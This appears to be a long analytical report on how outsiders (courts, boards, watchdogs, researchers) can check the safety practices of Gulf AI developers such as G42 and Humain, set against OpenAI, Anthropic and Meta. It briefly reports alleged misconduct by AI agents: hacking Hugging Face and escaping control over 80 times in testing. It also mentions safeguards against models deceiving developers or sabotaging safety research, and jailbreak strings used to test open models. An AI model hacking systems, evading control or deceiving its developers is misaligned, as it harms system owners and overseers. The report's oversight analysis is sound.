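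A private person can sue for compensation under civil law in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia also has administrative courts for claims against the government. But getting documents is much harder than in the United States. In the UAE's ordinary courts, a judge generally won't order the other side to produce a document unless the plaintiff identifies it and explains why it matters. Somebody harmed by a G42 model could ask for the record of its biological test only if they already knew the record existed.

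The courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market free zone apply English common law and order broader disclosure, but they only hear disputes connected to the zone. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the brother of G42's chairman, heads the judicial department in the rest of the emirate. A plaintiff might reasonably worry that a judge there would favour G42, though the family tie doesn't prove it.

### Could a foreign court do it instead?

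A plaintiff who sues abroad first has to deal with sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts don't normally judge another country's government. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 applies this protection to foreign states, their agencies, and companies in which the state directly owns most of the shares.

The main exception is for commercial activity. The lawsuit must concern business that the state does in the United States, or business elsewhere that has a direct effect there. Courts look at the kind of act and ignore its purpose, so a government that buys boots for its army is doing business, because anyone can buy boots. Selling access to an AI model would almost certainly count, and giving a model away might too, since private companies also do that.

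| Developer | Would it have immunity in an American court? |
|---|---|
| G42 | Probably not. Its chairman's government job doesn't make a private company part of the state. |
| TII | Probably, except for commercial activity, because it belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. |
| MBZUAI | Probably, except for commercial activity, because the government founded it and it serves a public purpose. |
| Humain | Unclear. The Public Investment Fund holds the shares, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that a state must own them directly. Humain could still claim to be an organ of the state. |

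The best test of the exception for a Saudi owner came in a dispute between two golf organisations. The Public Investment Fund financed LIV Golf, a rival to the American PGA Tour. When LIV and the PGA Tour sued each other in California in 2022, the Tour demanded documents and testimony from the fund and its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who both claimed immunity. In February 2023 a magistrate judge, Susan van Keulen, ordered them to comply, finding that the fund was the driving force behind the league and much more than an investor. A second judge upheld the order in April. The fund appealed, but in June the two sides announced a deal and dropped their lawsuits, so the public never saw most of what the fund would have had to hand over.

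If a dispute arose over Humain's business in the United States, a judge could use the same reasoning to order the fund to produce documents. The plaintiff would have to show that the fund was as closely involved in that business as it was in LIV. So far most of Humain's customers and data centres are in Saudi Arabia, which would make this difficult.

After the golf deal, a US Senate subcommittee opened its own investigation. Al-Rumayyan declined to testify, so the senators subpoenaed the fund's advisers. The fund went to a Saudi court to stop them from handing over documents. In February 2024 the heads of four firms, McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Teneo and M. Klein & Company, told a hearing that they had withheld many of the documents because Saudi law prohibited disclosure and their employees in the kingdom could go to prison. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, rejected the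 idea that Saudi law could override an American subpoena.

American courts also take this view. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a foreign secrecy law doesn't remove a judge's power to order discovery, though the judge should take the law into account. In practice, though, the consultants had to weigh an American order against the safety of their staff. Nvidia, AMD and Cisco, which supply or work with Humain, could face a similar choice over their staff in Riyadh. The Senate's experience shows that anyone seeking Humain's safety records can't count on learning what a partner knows just because the partner has its headquarters in America.

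A plaintiff must also show that an American court has authority over a foreign company. Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi campaigner for women's right to drive, sued DarkMatter and three former American operatives in Oregon in December 2021. She alleged that they had hacked her iPhone for the UAE before her arrest there and forced return to Saudi Arabia, where she says she was tortured. In March 2023 the judge dismissed the case because it had too little connection with the United States. Al-Hathloul amended her complaint to say more about the alleged hacking while she was visiting the country, and in August 2025, more than three and a half years after she sued, the judge let her hacking claims proceed.

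*Alhathloul v. DarkMatter* shows that a private Emirati company that works for the government can be made to answer for its conduct in an American court, but only if enough of that conduct is connected to the United States. A lawsuit over a model that G42 trained and tested in Abu Dhabi for Emirati customers would probably fail this test. A lawsuit over a G42 model that ran on American servers and harmed someone in Texas would have a much better chance.

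Once a case gets that far, refusing to cooperate is risky. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, in California in 2019. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were governments, but the appeals court rejected the claim. When NSO later failed to hand over its computer code properly, the judge punished it by accepting part of WhatsApp's case, and in December 2024 she found NSO liable. A court that can't get G42's records could similarly assume they would have hurt G42's defence.

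A plaintiff can also seek documents from an American partner without suing the Gulf developer in the United States. Under a federal law, section 1782, someone involved in a lawsuit abroad can ask an American court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence. A plaintiff suing G42 in Abu Dhabi could ask for records held by Microsoft or Cerebras. The judge may refuse, and the partner may never have seen the safety tests, but the plaintiff wouldn't have to overcome G42's immunity or prove that an American court had authority over G42.

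The chairmen are harder to reach in court. In 2022 the fiancée of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul, was suing Mohammed bin Salman in Washington. That September the king made him prime minister, and the US government then told the court that he had immunity as a head of government. The judge dismissed the claims against him in December, but wrote that he was uneasy about the circumstances of the appointment. Sheikh Tahnoon doesn't hold an office that gives him the same blanket protection. He could claim immunity for what he does as national security adviser, but he would find it harder to argue that chairing G42 is an official act.

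## Can a board overrule the owner?

Directors can ask managers for safety test records at the next board meeting without a court order, and in most companies they can also dismiss the chief executive. A board isn't strictly an outside check, because directors work inside the company. But directors who don't depend on the managers or the main owner can serve some of the same purposes by detecting and penalizing breaches, although they usually keep what they learn confidential.

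A board's independence depends on who appoints and removes its members, what information it can see, and which decisions it can block. A panel of eminent professors isn't independent if the chief executive can dissolve it. Directors whom nobody can remove are still of little use if managers hide test results from them or if the board can only give advice.

### OpenAI after the failed dismissal

In 2023 OpenAI's board looked unusually independent because it ran the non-profit that controlled the business and could dismiss Sam Altman without asking the investors. It dismissed him on 17 November, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. The directors most concerned about safety soon left the board (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a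 safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

The board had also struggled to stay informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could put enough pressure on it to reverse the decision.

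In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

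The most important conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chairman can't be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive. The first chairman under these rules was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' returns.

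Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the Foundation gives up control of the company. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI can't end the agreement on its own, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring. Hedley counted the committee's power to halt releases and the directors' duty to consider only the mission as "silver linings".

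OpenAI does worse on appointments. The Foundation's directors choose the company's directors, but nearly all of them sit on both boards, so they mostly appoint and oversee themselves. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, says that Altman selected the current board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets a modest remedy. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chairman, had to be off the company's board. The deadline fell in late October 2026, and anyone can check compliance by comparing the two lists of directors.

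The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but because it failed, it mostly supports his view. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question either, because the company's own head of safety systems defended the decision. A better test would be a release that Altman wanted and the committee refused.

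### Anthropic's trust and its stock listing

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors and hold a special share that lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. In October 2026 the four sitting trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

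The Trust can't stop a release directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can block company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the Trust acts through the directors it chooses. To block a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade those directors or replace them.

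Even the Trust's majority can lapse when one of its seats is vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of its four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) promises the Trust's directors a majority of the "authorized" members, a count that includes vacant seats.

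Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq in November 2026 moved power from investors to the founders. The seven co-founders jointly received one special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Investors had previously elected one of those three. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

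Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent, but Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that their votes decide a question only if most of the founders can't agree. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the arrangement, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

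The new structure also limits the Trust. One of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trustees pick someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. This comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without challenge, less than a majority. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

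Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the Trust. Fried thought this made the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. The same fear could also keep them from acting when they should. Outsiders can't check the exact rules, because the Trust's governing agreement isn't public. The Trust also hasn't faced a public fight with management like the one OpenAI's board lost.

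### Meta's controlling shareholder

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, and his special shares give him about 60 per cent of the votes, enough to replace any director. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to end this arrangement, but his votes have defeated them. Meta's board is therefore almost as dependent on its chairman for appointments as a Gulf developer's board is.

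The difference is that even a small shareholder in a Delaware company can later sue its directors on the company's behalf. The directors owe legal duties to the company and all its shareholders. Meta's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors over the company's privacy failures, and in 2025 the defendants agreed to settle for $190 million. These duties protect the company and its investors more directly than the public, but a director who ignored a serious safety warning would have reason to worry about a lawsuit.

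### G42's board and committees

The Americans on G42's board are probably the directors most free to disagree with its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice-chairman, joined when Microsoft invested in 2024. He doesn't owe his career to Sheikh Tahnoon, who couldn't easily remove him without damaging a partnership that G42 needs. Smith can also ask for any safety report that reaches the board.

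But Smith has only one seat, and no public evidence shows that Microsoft can veto a model release. Microsoft also has a business reason to stay on good terms with G42, which is its partner as well as its investment. If Smith lost an argument over safety, he would normally have to keep it confidential, so outsiders might learn of it only if he resigned. The assurance agreement that came with Microsoft's investment may give the company more leverage than the seat does.

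G42's specialist safety bodies are all internal. The table combines those in its February 2025 announcement and its October 2025 report.

| Body | Members or source of authority | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Governance Board | Four company officers | Oversees compliance with the framework, safety protocols and incidents |
| Executive Council | "Derives its authority from the CEO" | Approves policies and supervises the system |
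| Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee | Members not named | Evaluates and approves frontier and other high-risk uses |
| Review Committee | Members not named | Can ask for changes or, "in extreme cases", halt a project |
| Responsible AI Team | G42 specialists | Signs off projects |

G42 put its top lawyer, Martin Edelman, on the Frontier AI Governance Board with Alexander Trafton, who runs technology risk, and two responsible-AI executives, Andrew Jackson and Adele O'Herlihy. All four worked for the company whose models they were to judge, though the announcement described these arrangements as "independent governance mechanisms". Edelman also signed the World Liberty purchase for the chairman's investment company.

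Putting officers on a safety committee is not unusual, because they know the models and can act quickly. Western developers also have internal groups that review test results before a release. At OpenAI, a committee oversees those internal reviewers. Its chairman doesn't sit on the company's board, and a state official must be told about changes to the committee's powers. G42's internal reviewers instead have the chief executive directly above them.

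The Review Committee comes closest to an independent body. G42 describes it as free of conflicts of interest with any team in the group, and it can halt a project before release or investigate incidents afterward. Suppose it halts a large successor to Jais because the safeguards are too weak, and the head of the business unit objects. The head could apply for a temporary exception under G42's general risk-management rules. The objection could also go to the Executive Council and then to the chief executive, Peng Xiao, who answers to Sheikh Tahnoon's board.

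G42 doesn't explain who can reverse a halt. Unless an unpublished rule prevents it, Xiao could presumably overrule the committee, and the chairman could overrule Xiao. Neither would have to tell anyone outside the company. G42 could also change the committee's members or abolish the committee without notifying a regulator.

The Executive Council does report beyond the managers, to G42's board, on how the company handles safety concerns, including whether staff have good reasons to raise them. It also reports to shareholders on its own work "as required". If these reports disclosed that managers had overruled the Review Committee, Smith and the other foreign directors could object in a meeting, and Microsoft could threaten to end the partnership. This is a real check, but it depends on what managers choose to put in the reports and how much Microsoft is willing to risk.

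### Humain's chairman

Mohammed bin Salman has chaired Humain since its launch, according to Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025). The company has no widely known safety committee with power to halt a release. It may have an internal one, but its other directors would still have difficulty overruling the chairman in any serious dispute.

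In an ordinary company, a director who thinks the chairman is being reckless can appeal to the shareholders. Humain's chairman is the crown prince, who also runs the government and the fund that owns the company, so the appeal would go back to him, and only the king, his father, ranks above him.

Humain's planned stock listing could change this a little. Saudi rules require at least a third of a listed company's directors to be independent. Shareholders elect directors by cumulative voting, so they can put all their votes behind one candidate. On a board of nine, investors with just over 10 per cent of the shares could elect a director even if the fund opposed the candidate. That director could see board papers and ask awkward questions, but would still lose whenever the fund's directors voted together against them.

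Aramco is the best guide to what a listing might achieve. The state oil company sold shares to the public in 2019 and has several experienced foreign directors. In January 2024 it announced that the energy ministry had ordered it to stop expanding its production capacity from 12 million to 13 million barrels a day, a project it had been working on for years. The listing made the decision public but didn't give the board a veto over it.

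### Would a royal owner be more cautious?

Critics of this kind of ownership argue that no board can be independent under a royal chairman, whatever its rules say. Directors who oppose him risk more than their seats, because his family or government may also control their other jobs, their business licences and the prosecutors. They know this, so he rarely has to threaten anyone. Managers may also stop bringing him bad news, which would make the board's information unreliable.

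The evidence for this argument is strongest in Saudi Arabia. In November 2017 the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, in what the government called a campaign against corruption. Many handed over money or assets before their release. There is no proof that anyone was detained for disagreeing in a boardroom, but a Saudi director would have good reason to remember the detentions. At Neom, which the crown prince chairs, internal auditors found and documented evidence that managers had manipulated projections. This fits the idea that managers hide bad news, but the company's own auditors were still able to uncover it.

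The argument that directors cannot be independent is weaker for G42. Foreign directors have less to fear from its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, and he has a commercial reason to listen to them because G42 depends on American chips. Smith can disagree with him, but nothing in G42's published structure obliges the sheikh to give way.

The opposite argument is that a single owner with a long horizon can impose caution that ordinary shareholders would resist. A company with impatient investors may release a model early to meet a revenue target or keep up with a rival. A ruling family that expects to hold its investment for decades can wait, and it has much to lose if a model causes a disaster at home. It could also stop a release without winning a vote.

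Anthropic's founders rely on part of this reasoning. They took 50.1 per cent of the votes partly to protect the company from shareholder pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives an example of that pressure in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors had a duty to accept, even if they believed he was the wrong person to run it. A controlling owner who cared about the company's purpose could have refused.

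Independent guardians can also make things worse, according to a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter that Gioino describes. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over several months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

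Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who dismissed Altman over his honesty ended up with less influence over safety. They found only three companies that had ever given such guardians power over investors, and the third is Anthropic. The two failures show that this kind of board can backfire, but not that a company without one would be safer.

There is much less evidence that a single owner is more careful. Aramco's cancelled expansion shows that a Gulf government can order a large company to hold back, but the decision concerned oil supply and the government's spending plans, not public safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with special voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. These figures suggest that concentrated control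 needn't hurt investors, but they don't measure caution.

The Western companies controlled by one person are not encouraging examples. Zuckerberg's control of Meta let him keep funding virtual reality and related projects that lost more than $70 billion, which a less secure chief executive would probably have had to cut much sooner. Musk dominates xAI, which released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised. An owner with control can ignore pressure for quick profits, but may use that freedom to take larger risks. Both Gulf governments want to become leading AI powers, and national ambition can push a developer to move quickly just as investors can.

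There is no well-known case of a Gulf ruler delaying an AI model because it was unsafe. It could have happened in private, since G42 and Humain have no general duty to publish such a decision. Even a chairman with a good record would offer limited reassurance, because a new chairman at either company could immediately reverse his predecessor's caution. Fried argues that a governance structure has to work under successors who are "not as congenial" as today's leaders.

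## Who outside the company reads its promises and tests its models?

A safety framework is a public document, so anyone can check whether the company has changed it or ignored it. In the West, a handful of non-profits and academics do this regularly. They can do it without a board seat or a court order, but they have only what companies publish, what leaks, and what they learn by testing models themselves. G42 gives them little material, and the other three Gulf developers give them even less.

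### Silent revision

Companies often rewrite their frameworks, and someone who reads only the newest version can't tell what was removed. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much of this change companies disclose. He collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, including G42's, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions.

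Zhu broke the frameworks down into individual commitments and traced 710 of them across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The commitments ranged in firmness from "must" to "may". A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, firmness or responsible party, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result, but not if it only reworded the commitment.

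For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. If they would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account pointed only to the general area, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
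- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four all belonged to xAI, which had published none and so has no rate. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, was 64 per cent (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30 per cent.

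Google DeepMind only partly announced a change to one of its thresholds. The threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, had given a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. The next version dropped the number, while DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention this.

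Most changes weakened the frameworks. Zhu counted 306 material changes across all twelve pairs, excluding new commitments. In 230 (75 per cent), the company weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of these 230 changes were silent, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to make the change itself clear.

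Redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit, disclose changes better than long explanations do. Anthropic's account of its largest revision ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, and the one that Zhu traced in full marked all five material changes. California and the EU require companies to explain their revisions, but Zhu argues that companies should also have to list each material change and its direction.

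The study's main weakness is that no human other than Zhu independently coded the changes. The other independent coders were all versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Such judgements affect the lenient rate more, which fell from 53 to 30 per cent as Zhu reviewed disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that readers can't identify most changes from a company's own account is therefore more reliable than any figure for how many changes go completely unmentioned.

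Zhu's collection contains only one version of G42's framework, dated 6 February 2025, so G42 has no silent revision rate. That shouldn't count in its favour, because the company hadn't updated its thresholds in a year and a half, while models improved enormously. Zhu's comparison also excludes an apparent change to G42's governance board, because it covers only versions of frameworks and the change appears only in a separate report.

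Zhu's copy of the G42 framework came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves old web pages. This doesn't show that G42 took the document down, but archived copies can help readers notice when a company changes its framework. By late March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number and deleted a few words, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the strongest in existence. Only someone with the older file could have noticed. TII, MBZUAI and Humain, which have no framework, aren't in the collection.

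### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute examines companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it sent nine companies a survey and collected evidence on them until 3 June. It used 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F.

| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
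|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so poor marks aren't confined to one political system. Among the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe, according to the Future of Life Institute. The index made these changes easier to see, but a lower grade evidently wasn't enough to prevent them.

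The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute itself organised, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

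No Gulf developer appears in the index, mostly because Gulf developers are behind the frontier. The institute chose companies mainly by their April 2026 position on Arena, a public ranking of models, and by their continued investment in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and the Chinese companies met the requirement for Asia. The index also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which all develop models. Humain didn't release its largest model until September.

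But the institute can make exceptions. It kept DeepSeek for another edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. It also plans to cover more regions, and it could treat a developer's computing capacity as a reason to start rating it early. If the institute began rating Humain only after the company had trained a frontier model, the ratings would not show how its safety practices had changed before then.

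The institute doesn't publish the cost of adding a company. Judging by its method, staff would have to gather evidence for 37 indicators, some of it in Arabic, run or find results for several safety benchmarks, and explain Emirati and Saudi law to the reviewers, as they already do for Chinese law. Some of this work is already done for G42, because SaferAI has assessed its safety framework and the index uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for safety frameworks. A few people could probably do the rest in weeks.

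Lack of evidence would be a harder problem than lack of staff time. The institute relies on investigative journalism for practices that companies don't disclose, and little of that journalism has covered safety testing in the Gulf. Many of the entries for Humain would probably be blank, but the blanks would still be useful because they would show customers and investors what the company hadn't disclosed. Humain could respond by answering the survey, or ignore it as four of the nine rated companies did.

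### The Midas Project and California's law

The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, tries to catch individual broken promises. Its Watchtower site logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The group has also accused OpenAI at least twice in 2026 of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework.

The February accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Midas claimed that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one couldn't. The company conceded that the framework's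 wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Midas's September accusation is easier to check. In a framework published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 in preview and final versions, and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, but Midas pointed out that it doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

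Neither accusation is known to have led to a fine. Midas can't enforce SB 53 itself, because only the attorney general can. But its work shows that a few people can use public documents to check a company's promises when those promises are specific. G42's promises would be harder to check because their wording is less specific. For example, it promises a transparency report with key insights, but not a published rating for every model.

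California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly over the July attack in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Bonta also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

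Campaign groups have also gone to court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other non-profits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups are asking for a court order, not damages. They may struggle to show they are entitled to sue, because California generally requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. If they can show this, they could use discovery to obtain safety records that Midas can't get.

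### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Discovery can also work against watchdogs. During its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding or directing its critics. Midas and Encode said he wasn't funding them.

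The requests covered much more than Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, Midas's founder, said that OpenAI wanted records of his group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the company's restructuring. He also said that insurers afterwards refused to cover Midas. The lack of insurance could matter more than the subpoena, because one defamation suit could bankrupt a group with such a small budget.

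OpenAI had a legitimate interest in whether a rival was paying for the campaign against it, but it didn't need a list of Midas's press contacts to find out. Several people publicly criticised the subpoenas, including an OpenAI executive. Midas kept working and made new accusations within months. The episode shows that a rich company can make criticism expensive even in a country with strong legal protection for speech. But Johnston and Calvin could object in court, talk to reporters and keep working without risking prison.

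### Civil society law in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Anyone founding a watchdog like the Midas Project in Abu Dhabi would need a government licence. The 2023 decree-law that requires this of associations in the UAE also bars them from taking part in politics, and they need approval to work with groups abroad or receive money from them. Officials might well license a society that promotes AI safety in general, but they would have much less reason to license one that planned to accuse the national security adviser's company of breaking its promises.

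The authorities have acted against established groups, too. In 2011 they dissolved the elected boards of the UAE's lawyers' and teachers' associations after both associations backed a call for democratic reform. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial over the Justice and Dignity Committee, an advocacy group that the government described as a terrorist organisation. Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer and human rights campaigner who was already in prison, received a further 15 years. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, notes that before his imprisonment he was repeatedly targeted with Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone.

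Saudi Arabia's 2015 law also requires a licence, which the authorities can refuse if they think a group would harm national unity or public order. In 2013, a court in Riyadh had already dissolved the Saudi Civil and Political Rights Association, which had documented abuses without a licence, and sentenced two of its founders, Mohammad al-Qahtani and Abdullah al-Hamid, to ten and eleven years in prison. Al-Hamid died in custody in 2020. Neither country has a well-known independent group that monitors AI developers.

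Most independent criticism therefore comes from exiles and groups elsewhere in the region. In an article on Gulf investment in AI, SMEX argues that state control of AI is dangerous where dissent is a crime and oversight is weak. It also sees benefits in models that understand Arabic dialects, since Western companies' systems often misread them. SMEX used only public sources, such as news reports and investment announcements, so it could describe who owned the developers but not how they tested their models.

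The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) raises similar concerns about Humain. The centre, which works largely from outside the countries it monitors, warns that a state-backed language model could shape what people learn about current events or help produce smear campaigns. It wants companies to assess human rights effects before they invest. Mansoor sat on its advisory board, so its staff know what a local partner might risk.

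Neither group has examined G42's biological threshold as Midas has examined OpenAI's risk tiers. They specialise in surveillance and free speech, and few of their supporters would ask for an audit of a safety framework. But they do cover misuse of AI by its owners, a danger that G42's framework leaves out. An expert in model testing could usefully work with them, though anyone in the UAE who gave them unpublished information might break the law against informing foreign organisations.

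### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Researchers can test Falcon, Jais and K2 Think without the developers' cooperation because the models' weights are public. They can repeat a test as often as they like and let others check the result. They can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests and then see what it can do, as G42 promises to do in its own in-depth tests.

The cost of this kind of test is modest. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes of memory, so the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 needs about 68 gigabytes and fits on one large AI chip with 80 gigabytes. Falcon 180B needs about 360 gigabytes, or at least five such chips, which a university can rent by the hour. In this one respect, the Gulf developers are easier to check than Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models' weights secret, so outsiders need the companies' permission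 to run such a test.

Outside testers have mostly found weaknesses common in models of this kind. In 2023 American researchers discovered strings of apparent nonsense that got many models, including an early Falcon, to answer harmful requests. A team that included researchers in Saudi Arabia later tested models with 522 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on subjects such as honesty, privacy and illegal activities. The 13-billion-parameter Jais scored no more than about 60 per cent, well behind OpenAI's GPT-4. The study suggests that researchers in the Gulf can publish unflattering results about a model, at least when the subject is technical and the model comes from a neighbouring country.

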